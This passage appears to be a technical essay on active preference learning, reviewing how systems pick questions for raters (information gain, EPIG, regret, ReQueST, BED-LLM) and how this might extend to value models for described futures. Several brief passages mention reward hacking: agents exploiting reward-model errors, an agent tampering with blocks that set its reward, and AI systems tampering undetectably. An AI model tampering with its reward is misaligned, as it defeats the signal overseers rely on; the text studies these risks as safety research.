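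A program that chooses questions by their value of information, looking only one question ahead, can miss questions that change a decision only in combination. If we are 99 per cent sure that the rater prefers a federation, one contrary answer lowers this only to 84 per cent, while two lower it to 22 per cent. Since one answer can't change the decision, the program would never ask the first question. It would also have to recompute the best choice for every possible answer. Houlsby and colleagues reported that choosing questions by parameter information compared well with decision-theoretic methods, which had access to more information and needed much more computing time.

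### Predicting answers on the target set

Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, turned the prediction aim into an acquisition function called expected predictive information gain, or EPIG. For comparisons, let y be the rater's answer to a candidate query x. Let x* be a query drawn at random from the target set, and let y* be the answer that the rater would give to it. Then

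EPIG(x) = E[H(y*) − H(y* | y)]

where the average is over target queries x* and possible answers y. This is the expected mutual information between the answer we can get now and an answer we will want to predict later. In classification problems, maximising it is equivalent, up to a constant, to minimising the model's expected prediction error on the target set, as measured by log probability.

The program again works from a sample of hypotheses, but it calculates the probability of each answer to x* as well as to x. For each pair of answers, it multiplies the two probabilities under each hypothesis, then averages the products over the hypotheses to get the probability of that pair. If every pair is as probable as it would be if the answers were unrelated, as with the dinosaur question, the current answer gives no information about the later one. The program repeats this for each target query,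 so using 100 of them takes roughly 100 times as much computation as parameter information.

The two criteria can differ by any amount. In one example from the paper, the unknown is a function on a line, with a Gaussian process as the prior, and we care only about its values between 0 and 1. We take M noisy measurements at the points M, 2M, 3M and so on up to M². When M is large, these points are so far apart that each measurement gives about half a bit of information about the function, so a hundred measurements give about 50 bits. This total grows without bound as M increases. But the points also get further from the interval between 0 and 1, so the information about the function's values there approaches zero.

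Bickford Smith and colleagues found a milder version of this in practice. They trained a classifier on points in a plane, choosing 50 to label from a pool of 100,000. Choosing points for their parameter information did far worse than choosing at random, because it kept selecting extreme points that were irrelevant to the task. The problem grew with the size of the pool, since a larger pool contains more extreme points. EPIG avoided this problem. In a test with images of handwritten digits, the pool contained all ten digits in equal numbers, but the task was only to tell 1s from 7s. EPIG had a large advantage, and it still performed well when the program drew its target examples from the pool instead of the true target set.

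These labels were facts about points and images, not people's preferences. The paper also notes that parameters and predictions are tightly coupled in linear models, so learning the weights usually improves all the predictions. But this doesn't hold when some attribute never varies in the target set, as the dinosaur example shows.

A user may only need to know which option wins each comparison, not how likely the rater is to choose it. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) designs questions for this purpose. Suppose the estimated difference in score is 3 ± 2 for one pair and 0.2 ± 0.5 for another. We already know which option wins in the first pair but not in the second, even though the first estimate is less precise. The method divides the margin of error for each pair by the size of the true difference, and spreads the questions so that the largest of these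 ratios is as small as possible. The true differences are unknown, so the practical version approximates them as answers come in.

This directs effort towards near-ties. That may be a poor use of the rater's time when the goal is to make a decision, because choosing the wrong side of a near-tie does little harm. Zhao and Jun reply that a model can correctly identify the best of three answers and still be unable to rank the other two.

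### Picking the best option

Robots rarely need a full ranking. Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, point out that very different weights can lead to the same best path, so a program can ask many questions to distinguish weights that would make the robot behave identically. They drew 3,000 random sets of weights for a simulated car and compared each with a user's true weights. The errors in the weights were spread evenly, while those in the resulting paths fell into a few clusters.

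They measure the harm from a mistake by its regret. Let P be the best path under weights w and Q the best path under weights v, and let c(P, v) be the cost of P under v. If v is correct but the robot uses w, the regret is

r(w, v) = c(P, v) / c(Q, v).

A regret of 1 means that P is as good as Q, and a regret of 3 means that it costs three times as much. The program then selects the pair of paths with the highest value of

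P(w) × P(v) × [r(w, v) + r(v, w)]

where P(w) and P(v) are the current probabilities of the two sets of weights. The user therefore compares two paths that could each be the best, and where a wrong choice between them would be costly. In our example, the two governments would be candidates, but the ruined worlds would not, because neither is the best option under any hypothesis.

The simulations compared choosing questions by regret with choosing them by parameter information, over ten questions and 200 runs per task. In a driving task with four features, parameter information recovered the weights more accurately, but the final paths were equally good. In a task with 19 features, a mobile robot had to learn which parts of a building to use or avoid. Both methods estimated the weights poorly, but after five questions regret had found the best path in nearly every run, while parameter information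 still had a mean path error of about 15 per cent after eight. The questions chosen by regret were also easier to answer in the driving task, where the simulated user gave the expected answer with a mean probability of 0.94, compared with 0.84 for parameter information.

Wilde and colleagues also tested whether performance in one situation predicts performance in another. When they changed the other car's starting position, the path error in the original situation correlated at 0.92 with the error in the new ones, while the weight error correlated at only 0.28. In the building, neither error predicted performance in new situations. Each feature there described one area, so learning to avoid one corridor didn't help with routes elsewhere.

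When regret is applied to futures, a hypothesis with a probability of one in a thousand can determine the next question if it makes the stakes ten thousand times larger. This problem doesn't arise with a small robot. If some hypotheses allow for astronomically good or bad futures, the program may keep asking about those. An information criterion avoids this because it doesn't multiply by the stakes, but it also ignores real stakes.

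Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021), in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, combine the two ideas. Their options are policies, which are rules for choosing actions, and a policy's return G is the total reward it is expected to earn. The program works as follows:

1. Draw several reward functions from the posterior and find an approximately optimal policy for each. These are the candidates.
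2. Pick the two candidates, π₁ and π₂, for which G(π₁) − G(π₂) is most uncertain.
3. Ask the query whose answer y gives the most information about that difference, which means maximising I(G(π₁) − G(π₂); y).

In their illustration, a robot gathers food for someone and can take only four steps. It doesn't know how much the person likes cherries, pears, apples or corn. Both plausible routes pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the robot needs to ask only about the apple and the corn. A program designed to learn all the rewards equally well would ask four questions instead of two.

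The query doesn't have to show either candidate. This is useful for futures, because a simple question about one attribute may help us choose between two worlds that are too complicated to describe to a rater. The program also doesn't directly estimate which policy is optimal, because keeping a probability for every possible policy would take too much computation, and the exact winner is unimportant when the leading candidates are almost equally good.

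Lindner and colleagues tested this on simulated robots that had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal, with simulated ratings of short clips of movement. The table shows how far each method's return fell short of the best policy's after 20 ratings.

| Method | Swimming robot | Walking robot |
|---|---|---|
| Random questions | 11.8 | 15 |
| Information about all rewards | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| Information about the difference, candidates updated 20 times | 2.4 | 2.2 |
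| Information about the difference, candidates updated once | 7.6 | 12 |

Choosing questions for information about all the rewards worked no better than choosing them at random. The better policies did not necessarily come with a more accurate reward model overall. The new method's advantage was less consistent elsewhere. The two information criteria performed similarly in a simple driving task, and the new method did worse than random selection in a few standard locomotion tasks. With full updates, it took about 40 hours to run in the corridor, while the others took two or three.

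A later experiment shows the same gap between knowing rewards and acting well. In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (2025), a program that chose questions by parameter information reduced the error in the rewards by 84 and 97 per cent in two navigation tasks, relative to the best competing method, but the accuracy of the resulting policies rose by only 5 and 1 percentage points. Accuracy in the second task had little room to improve because it was already about 90 per cent before the first question. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which concerns learning from an expert's actions, uses one acquisition function for learning the rewards and another for acting well. In small grid worlds, each function matched or outperformed earlier methods at its own task.

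### One formula for different aims

Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues went a step further in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, where the designer supplies the aim as a function f(w, w′). It is high when the reward functions with parameters w and w′ agree in whatever respect matters, such as how they rank the trajectories in the target set. The acquisition function then follows in four steps:

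1. Ideally, we would choose questions so that the learned reward function agrees with the rater's true one, but we don't know the true one.
2. We therefore draw two hypotheses, w and w′, from the posterior, treat w′ as the truth, and calculate how well w agrees with it on average.
3. For each candidate query, we average this expected agreement over the possible answers q, weighting each answer by its probability P(q).
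4. Calculating a new posterior for every answer would take too long. Bayes' rule lets us replace P(w | q) with P(w) × P(q | w) / P(q), and likewise for w′. This puts P(q) in the denominator twice, and one of them cancels with the weight from step 3.

The result is

score(Q) = Σ E[P(q | w) × P(q | w′) × f(w, w′)] / P(q)

where the sum is over the answers and E is an average over pairs of hypotheses from the current posterior. One sample of hypotheses is therefore enough to score every candidate query.

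We can apply this to the government and dinosaur questions. Let f be 0 if two hypotheses rank all the futures in the target set in the same order, and −1 if they don't. Only a affects the ranking, so before either question, two random hypotheses disagree half the time and the expected value of f is −0.50. The dinosaur question leaves it at −0.50. After the government question, one value of a has probability 0.95 and the other 0.05, so two random hypotheses disagree with probability 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095. This gives the government question the higher score, −0.095, so the program selects it.

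The paper shows that parameter information is a special case in which f is the logarithm of the posterior probability of w. Here f depends on the rater's answers, so it isn't quite a fixed measure of agreement between two reward functions. The substitution in step 2 matters more for a value model. The formula rewards agreement among the hypotheses, even when they agree because they all share the same mistake.

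Ellis and colleagues tried three versions of f. One checks whether each reward function gives a high probability to the answers that the other predicts, on a chosen set of queries. Another turns the rewards of a chosen set of trajectories into choice probabilities and compares the two resulting lists. The last uses the EPIC distance, an existing measure that ignores differences between reward functions that cannot change the best policy. They compared these with parameter information in three experiments, each with a source domain for the questions and a different target domain for the finished model:

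- In an artificial task, each trajectory had 15 features and the reward was a weighted sum of them. In the source domain, every feature followed a bell curve around 0. In the target domain, ten of them were always very close to −1 or +1, and the other five were unchanged.
- In a robotics simulator, an arm had to learn where to hold a spoon when feeding a patient. The questions showed one model of arm, a Sawyer, but the learned reward was for another, a Jaco.
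- In a language task, the questions compared comments from a Reddit forum for veterinary advice, and the target was a philosophy forum. The features included readability, sentiment and relevance to the original post.

The new criteria beat parameter information in all three experiments, by up to 85 per cent. But the version of f that matched the final test wasn't always best. In the Reddit task, the version based on predicted answers also did best on the measure based on choice probabilities.

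All the answers in these experiments were simulated from a known reward function and a logistic response model, tuned so that about 95 per cent of the answers agreed with the true rewards. This includes the Reddit task, where the comments were real but the "preferences" came from 50 random lists of weights. The experiments show that the formula works when the response model is right and the designer has examples from the target domain. No test with human raters appears to have followed.

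Later researchers have mostly continued to choose questions by how much information they give about the reward model's parameters. Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026) used this criterion in *CRED* because it measures uncertainty about the weights directly, although their system could use others. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* still calls it the state of the art for reward models with few parameters.

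Another way to direct the questions is to change the prior rather than the criterion. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, a robot first learns from demonstrations, then works out which features the person taught well, which they neglected and which are irrelevant to the task. The new prior keeps what the robot learned about the well-taught features, is flat for the neglected ones and puts the weights of the irrelevant ones near zero. When the robot then chooses questions for the information they give about the parameters, it asks about the neglected features. In simulation, this improved on the standard method by up to 30.8 per cent with few questions, and in a study with real users it significantly improved the learned rewards.

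The same trick would remove the dinosaur question, because a prior that fixes b near zero leaves almost nothing to learn about b. But the rater may still care about b, and if the program shows pairs of worlds that differ in it, the model will explain the rater's choices by some other attribute. To prevent this, the designer would have to keep b the same in both options of every pair.

### When nobody can list the target set

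All of these methods except parameter information need examples of the target set or a way to find the best option under each hypothesis. An engineer can do this for a robot by simulating the Jaco arm or calculating the best route through a building. But a value model for futures may have to guide a capable optimiser, which is any system or institution that can search through many plans and carry out the one that scores highest. The target set is then every future the optimiser could bring about, which depends on technologies that don't exist yet and plans nobody has thought of.

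The digit experiment suggests that the query pool can stand in for an unknown target set. But a fifth of that pool was 1s and 7s, so it contained plenty of the digits the task required. A pool of described futures, by contrast, may leave out whole categories of reachable futures.

A wrong target set can also be worse than having no target set. Suppose a rater cares a lot about whether people settle other planets or leave them untouched, but every future in the designer's target set takes place on Earth. The predictive criterion then gives a question about other planets a score of zero, while parameter information would give it one bit if the rater answered with certainty.

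One answer is to use the futures that the current value model scores highest as the target set, as Lindner and colleagues do with policies. An optimiser will try to bring about whatever scores highest, so errors there do the most damage. Nobody has to list the target futures in advance, and the set changes as the model learns. These updates mattered in the corridor tests, where the swimming robot lost about three times as much return with one update as with twenty. The rater would also see more appealing options. *Improving User Experience in Preference-Based Optimization of Reward Functions for Assistive Robots* (2024) compared choosing questions for parameter information with two methods that move towards options the user likes. With simulated users, all three methods learned the preferences about equally well after thirty questions, except when there were many features, but the questions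 chosen for parameter information included far worse options along the way.

However, finding a favourite means searching all possible futures for the best one under a given set of weights, and we have no world simulator that would allow this. A program can search through descriptions instead, but the highest-scoring description may be of a world that no one could bring about. The questions would then make the model's scores more accurate for impossible utopias. Searching for options that the model scores too highly has the same problem.

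Asking only about the favourites can also leave the model's errors uncorrected. A future that scores badly under every sampled hypothesis never becomes a candidate, so the rater can't correct its score. The best future may also turn out to be unreachable, in which case the model must rank the others. Zhao and Jun's argument for learning the whole ranking is strongest in this case. Lindner and colleagues warn that their method may not be the best way to learn a reward model that generalises, because they designed it to find a good policy in one environment. A new technology creates a new environment in the sense that it changes which futures are possible.

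The other reply is to spread the questions as widely as possible. Covering simple combinations takes few questions. With twenty yes-or-no attributes, eight well-chosen descriptions are enough to show every pair of attributes in all four combinations of yes and no. The rater then sees each of these combinations at least once, though eight ratings are too few to learn how the rater values each one.

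But spreading questions evenly requires a list of attributes, or some other measure of how different two futures are, and an attribute that nobody thought of gets no coverage. It also uses most of the rater's time on worlds that no optimiser would choose. And if values are local, like the features in Wilde and colleagues' building, and each applies only in certain kinds of world, we will learn little about one kind from an answer about another.

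The two replies fail in different ways, so it makes sense to combine them. EPIG averages over the target set, so a designer could give 80 per cent of the weight to the current favourites and 20 per cent to a wide spread of other futures. Suppose comparisons among the favourites depend on the rater's view of government, and comparisons among the other futures depend on whether the rater thinks people should settle other planets. The government question is then worth 0.8 × 0.55 = 0.44 bits, and a question about other planets is worth 0.20 bits if the rater always answers it reliably. The program therefore asks about government first. A second government question would add only 0.07 bits, so it asks about other planets next. If the target set contained only the favourites, the program would never ask about other planets.

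The 20 per cent is a guess about how far to distrust the favourites, and someone has to make it before the ratings come in. It matters less if the value model has a narrow purpose. A city council that uses a value model to compare the forecast results of fifty draft plans can give the program all fifty forecasts as its target set, even if the raters never see any of them.

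## How can a system invent hypotheticals worth rating?

Most of the methods so far pick the best query from a pool, so they are limited to the cases already in it. If we draw 1,000 worlds at random from the 1,048,576 described by twenty yes-or-no attributes, the chance that any of them has one particular combination of fifteen attributes is about 3 per cent. If two views of what is valuable differ only about worlds with that combination, the ratings will probably never show which view the rater holds, however good the acquisition function is.

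Alternatively, a system can construct the hypotheticals itself. Sadigh and colleagues did this in 2017 with car trajectories that obeyed known physics. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) extended the idea to environments whose workings the system has to learn from recordings. Its method is called ReQueST, for "reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization".

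Their example is the trolley problem, in which a train driver can divert the train onto another track. A consequentialist judges actions by their results and diverts the train whenever that would harm fewer people. A deontologist thinks some actions are wrong whatever their results, and here refuses to divert the train onto anyone.

| People on the current track | People on the other track | Consequentialist | Deontologist |
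|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | Divert | Divert |
| 1 | 4 | Stay | Stay |
| 5 | 1 | Divert | Stay |

The two views agree in the common cases, where either one track is empty or the current track has fewer people on it. A rater could label thousands of these cases without revealing which view they hold. The case in the last row almost never occurs in the program's recordings, so the program has to invent it.

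### Four searches

ReQueST works as follows:

1. Train a generative model on recordings of the environment. It gives each trajectory τ a probability p(τ), which is the probability of the starting state multiplied by the probability of each later state, given the state and action before it.
2. Train an ensemble of four neural networks on the labels collected so far, starting with a few imperfect demonstrations. For each step of a trajectory, every network estimates the probabilities that the step is good, unsafe or neutral. Each category has a fixed reward, so the average of these estimates gives a predicted reward.
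3. Search for four new trajectories, each of which maximises a different acquisition function J(τ).
4. Ask the user to label every step of the four trajectories, retrain the networks, and repeat until the user is satisfied with the model's predictions.

The four searches look for:

- The most disagreement between the networks, because a label there is likely to change the model.
- The highest predicted reward, because some of these trajectories will actually be bad. An agent trained on the uncorrected model would exploit such errors, which is known as reward hacking.
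- The lowest predicted reward, because unsafe behaviour is rare in ordinary data and the model needs examples of it.
- The most novelty, measured by distance from the trajectories that the user has already labelled.

Only the search for disagreement corresponds to information gain. Reddy and colleagues measure disagreement by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between each network's prediction and the ensemble's mean prediction. They mention that they didn't compare this with mutual information, but for a single step the two are equal. If network i gives category c the probability pᵢ(c), and the mean is p(c), then the average over the networks of

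Σ pᵢ(c) × log(pᵢ(c) / p(c))

equals the entropy of the mean prediction minus the average entropy of the separate predictions. This is the formula H(q) − E[H(q | ω)] from before, with the four networks as the sample of hypotheses.

The two measures differ for a whole trajectory. ReQueST averages the scores of the steps, without accounting for the fact that fifty nearly identical steps will get nearly identical labels.

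The other searches are included partly because the ensemble's uncertainty is unreliable. Networks trained on the same labels can all make the same wrong prediction, and a search for disagreement then misses the error. In one test, an agent had to reach a goal region on a map. The demonstrations approached the goal from the lower left, so the model at first predicted even higher rewards beyond it, in the upper right corner. The search for the highest predicted reward produced hypotheticals in that corner, and the user's "neutral" labels corrected the error before any agent had acted on it.

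### The price of an unlikely case

Left to itself, a search would often produce nonsense, such as a car that jumps across the map between frames. Each search therefore maximises

J(τ) + λ × log p(τ)

where λ is a number that the designer chooses. The second term favours trajectories that the generative model considers likely.

If J is in bits and the logarithm has base 2, each halving of a trajectory's probability lowers its score by λ bits. Suppose the trolley dilemma would give us 1 bit and an ordinary scene none, but the ordinary scene is 1,000 times as likely. Since 1,000 is about 2^10, the program picks the dilemma only if λ is below about 0.10. If the ordinary scene were a million times as likely, λ would have to be below about 0.05.

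Reddy and colleagues tested the method on three tasks, all with simulated users. A program supplied the labels, using a known reward function or, for images of digits, the most similar labelled images.

| Task | Training and test conditions | Best λ | Most harmful search to remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising digits | Trained on 5 to 9, tested on 0 to 4 | Intermediate | Most disagreement |
| Navigating a map | Trained from a start far from a trap, tested from one near it | 0 | Most disagreement |
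| Car racing | Same conditions | Infinite | Lowest predicted reward |

An infinite λ here means every state must follow from the one before it according to the learned model. For the map, only zero and infinity were tested, and the task was designed so that zero should perform best.

The other searches contributed less consistently. The digits task didn't use the searches for high and low reward. Removing its search for novelty did harm at first but helped later, because the images this search produced had become repetitive. On the map, the program could do without any one of the searches except the one for disagreement.

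ReQueST performed at least twice as well as methods that could show the user only real trajectories from the training environment. On the map, it learned to recognise every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap. The other methods recognised none of the unsafe states, and their agents failed 75 per cent of the time.

But those methods had almost no chance of encountering the trap in training. When Reddy and colleagues tested the digit and map models under the training conditions instead, ReQueST did no better than the other methods, and sometimes worse. Inventing cases helped when the conditions in which the model was later used differed from those in training. Random samples from the same generative model are a fairer comparison. ReQueST was clearly better than random sampling in car racing and learned faster on the other two tasks. Each result comes from only three runs.

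The best setting of λ also seems to depend on how much the conditions change. Unrealistic queries helped when the test conditions were new and hurt when they were familiar. A value model for futures will face new conditions, which seems to favour a low λ. However, a simulated user correctly labels any trajectory, even one that a person couldn't make sense of, so these experiments leave out much of the difficulty that unrealistic queries would cause human raters.

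In car racing, Reddy and colleagues found that the search produced incomprehensible trajectories even at high values of λ. They solved this by starting each trajectory from a real recorded state and limiting its movements to those the learned model could produce. For distant futures, there are no recorded states to start from.

None of the three tasks required the program to invent a new kind of thing either. In the digits task, the generative model had already seen all ten digits, including the five missing from the training conditions. In the map task, the program could query any point. The trolley dilemma is similar, because trains, tracks and people appear in the ordinary cases and only their combination is rare.

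### A test with people

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tried the method with real people. An agent in a simulated 3D arena had to eat up to three apples, one of them behind a gate. In one version, it could fall off the edge, and in another, it could tamper with two blocks whose distance apart determined its reward.

Twenty contractors first spent eight hours each exploring the arenas, and their 160 hours of recordings were used to train a model to generate video. One contractor then spent eight hours rating 500 clips generated from random actions, and one spent two hours rating another 200, half of which maximised the predicted reward and half of which minimised it. The study didn't use the searches for disagreement or novelty. For each clip, the contractor drew a curve between −1 and 1 to show how well the agent was doing at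 each moment.

In the arena with the open edge, the agent trained with ReQueST ate two of the three apples on average. An agent that learned by trial and error from the true rewards ate all three, but even in the best case it fell off more than 900 times before it learned not to. ReQueST led to 3 to 20 times fewer falls in training, all of them mistakes the contractors made while exploring. In the arena with the blocks, the agent trained by trial and error mostly tampered with its reward, and only ReQueST could do the task.

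The type of rating mattered a lot. When Rahtz and colleagues replaced the curves with the original labels of good, unsafe and neutral, the agent struggled to eat even one apple consistently. Only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed the agent eating an apple, so the model had very few examples of a good outcome. A curve can show that the agent is getting closer to an apple even if it never reaches one.

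The experiment shows that people can give useful ratings of invented scenes, at least when the scenes are short videos of a simple room. It doesn't show that the searches improved the questions, because no version used random clips in both rounds. Performance stopped improving after about 250 ratings from the combined set, so the extra 200 may have added little.

The contractors were also applying a rule rather than expressing their own values. They had been instructed to base the curve on the distance to the nearest visible apple and to make it negative near an edge or a block. Someone who rates a future has no such rule to apply.

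Rahtz and colleagues point out two assumptions that would matter when people rate described futures. The first is that people can recognise an unsafe state, which the researchers consider reasonable for current tasks but perhaps not for later AI systems that tamper in ways people can't detect. The second is that danger usually comes with warning signs. An agent can learn to avoid an edge from clips in which it only gets close, but a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor can go from safety to disaster with almost no states in between. Similarly, descriptions of a society that could collapse suddenly may show nothing wrong until the collapse itself.

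### Questions from a language model

ReQueST searches by changing a trajectory slightly in whichever direction raises its score. This works for pixels and positions, but words can't change by a small amount. Programs that ask questions in ordinary language therefore have a language model write several candidate questions, and then score them.

Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, use one language model for almost every part of the calculation. A hypothesis can be any text, such as the name of an animal in Twenty Questions or a paragraph about someone's taste in films. In Twenty Questions, each round works as follows:

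1. The language model lists hypotheses that fit the answers so far. The program aims for at least 15.
2. The language model checks each hypothesis against every earlier answer. If it gives an answer a probability below 0.2 under some hypothesis, the program discards that hypothesis. The remaining ones all get the same probability.
3. The language model writes 15 candidate questions, usually after seeing the hypotheses and an instruction to divide them evenly.
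4. For each question, the language model estimates the probability of each answer under each hypothesis. The program uses these probabilities to calculate H(q) − E[H(q | ω)].
5. The program asks the question with the highest result.

In the paper's example, the target is already known to be a man born in the twentieth century. Asking "Is this person European?" gains 0.80 bits. Asking whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal gains only 0.01 bits, because the answer would be almost as uncertain even if we knew who the person was.

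Choudhury and colleagues write that earlier attempts with language models mostly ignored this remaining uncertainty, because they assumed that each hypothesis determines the answer. A program that assumes this might ask for someone's favourite ice cream to learn their taste in films.

The table shows how often GPT-4o identified the target within 20 questions. Each category contained 100 targets, and a language model gave the answers.

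| How the program chose its questions | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting | 45% | 45% | 34% |
| Prompting with written reasoning | 62% | 63% | 49% |
| Most even split of the hypotheses | 83% | 63% | 40% |
| BED-LLM, but the language model judges which question is best | 70% | 50% | 42% |
| BED-LLM, but with unfiltered hypotheses | 25% | 52% | 19% |
| BED-LLM | 93% | 86% | 64% |

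Across six language models and three categories, BED-LLM raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points over plain prompting. The calculation itself helped, since a language model did much worse when it just judged which of the same candidate questions was best.

Good hypotheses mattered even more. Without the filter and the measures to increase variety, BED-LLM did worse than plain prompting when the target was an animal or a thing. In one game, a language model had learned that the target was male but still listed Angela Davis and Rosa Parks. Sampling hypotheses separately also produces little variety. When Choudhury and colleagues drew 200 this way, most were one of a few famous people, such as Vincent van Gogh. BED-LLM therefore asks for a varied list in a single response.

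In a second experiment, on preferences, Choudhury and colleagues had a language model write profiles of 200 real people's taste in films, based on their ratings. Another language model played each person and answered five multiple-choice questions. The questioner then recommended ten films, which the model playing the person rated from 1 to 5. BED-LLM's recommendations got higher ratings than those from plain prompting, but the advantage was smaller than in Twenty Questions. The advantage was clearest when the questioner and the answerer were different kinds of language model. This is mildly encouraging for use with people, whose answers also differ from the questioner's predictions, but a language model acting out a written profile is probably more consistent than the person the profile describes.

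Other researchers give the language model a smaller role. Choudhury and colleagues describe a method by Handa and colleagues (2024) in which a language model only proposes the features, and a Bradley–Terry model learns a weight for each. For futures, this would keep the simple mathematics of weighted sums, and the language model could suggest attributes the designer had missed. Wang and colleagues (2025) instead train a language model on earlier questions and answers, and use its predictions to choose among a fixed set of multiple-choice questions. Their method wouldn't have to rely on guesses about people from a language model without this training, but somebody would first have to collect many answers.

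### Moving the calculation into training

Calculating information gain for every question is slow. With a 72-billion-parameter language model, BED-LLM took about two and a half hours to play the 100 animal games, while plain prompting took 26 minutes. The alternative is to amortise the calculation, which means doing it only during training, so that the finished model writes good questions directly.

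Hartmann and colleagues did this in the Twenty Questions experiment described earlier. They trained their models on 1,000 targets in 20 categories. From one point in a game, the language model produced eight different continuations, and training made those with above-average rewards more likely. The reward for information gain covered only the next question, while the reward for a correct guess covered three turns. For the first half of training, only correct guesses earned a reward, because the model had rarely made specific guesses.

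The finished models were 25 to 36 times faster than BED-LLM and did better in two of the four comparisons. In one of these, with a 14-billion-parameter model and animals as targets, BED-LLM did worse than even the untrained model, though Choudhury and colleagues had found it never did worse than plain prompting. Hartmann and colleagues used a different model size and a separate implementation, so we can't tell which caused the difference.

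Skill at Twenty Questions barely carried over to another subject. When the same models questioned a simulated patient, the smaller one's diagnostic accuracy rose from 46.7 to 47.6 per cent and the larger one's from 54.1 to 54.2. A model that asks about futures would therefore probably need training on questions about futures. It could still be rewarded for information gain, but not for a correct final guess, because nobody has a verified list of what a real person values. Hartmann and colleagues haven't yet separated the effects of the two rewards, so we don't know how well information gain would work alone.

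### Strange futures and confused raters

To use BED-LLM for futures, we could replace the hypotheses with short profiles of what a rater might value, and the questions with pairs of described worlds. We would also need to change the filter, which is reasonable for facts about animals but too strict for difficult choices between worlds. Suppose that a rater gives an unexpected answer one time in ten, and that the rater's true profile assigns such answers a probability of 0.10. This is below the filter's threshold of 0.2, so a single such answer permanently removes the true profile. The probability of this happening within ten questions is 65 per cent. Under Bayes' rule alone, the answer would only make the profile less likely, and later answers could restore it.

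A harder problem is that the question with the highest calculated information gain may be one that the rater can't understand. If a rater answers at random because a description is baffling, the true information gain is zero. But the usual response model assumes that the strangeness of the worlds doesn't affect how well the rater perceives their scores, so the program overestimates the information gain.

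We can add comprehension to the model. Suppose that two equally likely hypotheses predict opposite answers, each with probability 0.95, and that a rater who doesn't understand the question tosses a coin.

| Probability that the rater understands | Information gain |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.71 bits |
| 0.50 | 0.15 bits |
| 0.20 | 0.02 bits |

Halving the chance that a rater understands a question removes almost four fifths of the information. A perfect dilemma that the rater understands half the time gives about as much information as the earlier question about a large gain in health at a small cost to self-government, which gained 0.14 bits. The program should therefore often prefer a plain question, even if it separates the hypotheses poorly. It needs to estimate how likely people are to understand each description. The designer could get this estimate by asking a separate group to explain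 some descriptions in their own words and counting how often they get the main points right.

This only covers understanding what a description means. Judging a whole world is harder than judging how well an agent runs a public transport system or plans a long course of drug treatment, and Reddy and colleagues warn that users may be unable to do even those meaningfully. They suggest having other AI systems help users evaluate the agent's performance.

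The realism term in ReQueST was meant to keep queries comprehensible, but it would work badly for futures. It penalises whatever is unlikely according to past data, and the futures we most need a value model for may be unlike anything in the past. Suppose the generative model makes an unfamiliar world 2^100 times less likely than a familiar one. A choice between two options gives at most 1 bit, so the program can choose a question about the unfamiliar world over one about the familiar world only if λ, the weight on the realism term, is below 0.01. With a weight that low, it will also accept equally unlikely gibberish, because the probability doesn't distinguish strange but meaningful worlds from meaningless ones.

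The term would even penalize explanations in written descriptions. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its words, so every extra word lowers it. If each word lowers the log-probability by 4 bits on average, a fifteen-word sentence explaining an unfamiliar institution lowers it by 60 bits. Averaging the log-probability per word would remove the penalty for length, but unfamiliar content would still score lower.

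BED-LLM has no explicit realism term, but it can only choose among the 15 questions that the language model writes. These will nearly always be readable. However, a question that the model would write once in a million attempts will almost never be among them, even if it is the one that separates two views of what is valuable.

One problem is that "realistic" combines two requirements, that a future could happen and that people can understand it. In car racing, a trajectory that followed the learned physics met both, but a described future may meet only one. A world ruled by dragons is easy to imagine and common in books, but it can't happen, while a world run by minds that can copy themselves might be possible and is very hard to picture. It would be better to measure the two separately. The response model should include an estimate of how well people understand a question, which would lower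 the expected information from confusing ones. Whether a world could happen determines which predictions the finished value model will have to make, so that estimate should be used to choose the target set.

Another option is to score the realism of a world's parts but not of their combination. The trolley dilemma would then not be penalized, since all its parts are ordinary. A program could combine long lives, a world government and an empty countryside in ways that no book has described, and a rater would still understand each part. But some futures may contain new parts, such as a kind of mind or relationship that has never existed. The program could describe these only by comparing them with something familiar, and the rater might then judge the familiar thing instead of the future.

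## What changes when the options are descriptions of whole worlds?

Someone who reads that one government rules the planet and nobody dies of disease learns two facts about a world and has to imagine the rest, whereas a video of a simulated car changing lanes shows the whole trajectory. This difference affects every part of the method.

| Part of the method | Trajectories | Described worlds |
|---|---|---|
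| Option | A complete list of states and actions | A text that leaves out most of the world |
| Features | Measurements, such as speed or distance from another car | Attributes that the designer writes into the text, or numbers that a language model derives from it |
| Response model | The answer depends on the difference in score | The answer also depends on what the rater assumes about everything the text leaves out |
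| Main cost of a question | Often computing time | The rater's time for reading and thinking |
| Check against reality | People can watch the robot act on the learned weights | Nobody can visit the world |

A designer can write each description from a list of attributes, so that its features are known exactly. If a language model writes the descriptions, someone has to work out afterwards which attributes they contain. The designer can instead use a language model's internal representations as the features, as reward models for chatbots do. This requires no list, but there are then hundreds or thousands of weights to learn.

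Reading is now the slow part of the process. At 240 words a minute, a rater needs two and a half minutes to read two 300-word descriptions. Even without stopping to think, the rater could get through at most 192 such pairs in an eight-hour day, and the answers would carry at most 192 bits. It therefore makes sense to use far more computing time on each question than the robotics experiments did.

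Losing the last check is the most serious problem. Bıyık and colleagues could show their participants the best trajectory under the learned weights and ask whether they liked it. With worlds, a designer can hold back some of the rater's answers and test whether the value model predicts them, but those answers are also about descriptions. If raters always skip the last paragraph of a long text, a model that ignores it will pass the test.

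### One text, many worlds

With twenty yes-or-no attributes, a text that settles five of them fits 2^15 = 32,768 different worlds. The rater's answer then depends on their values, V, and on their beliefs, B, about what the text left out. If they average over the worlds they consider possible, the score of a description x is

S(x) = Σ B(w | x) × V(w)

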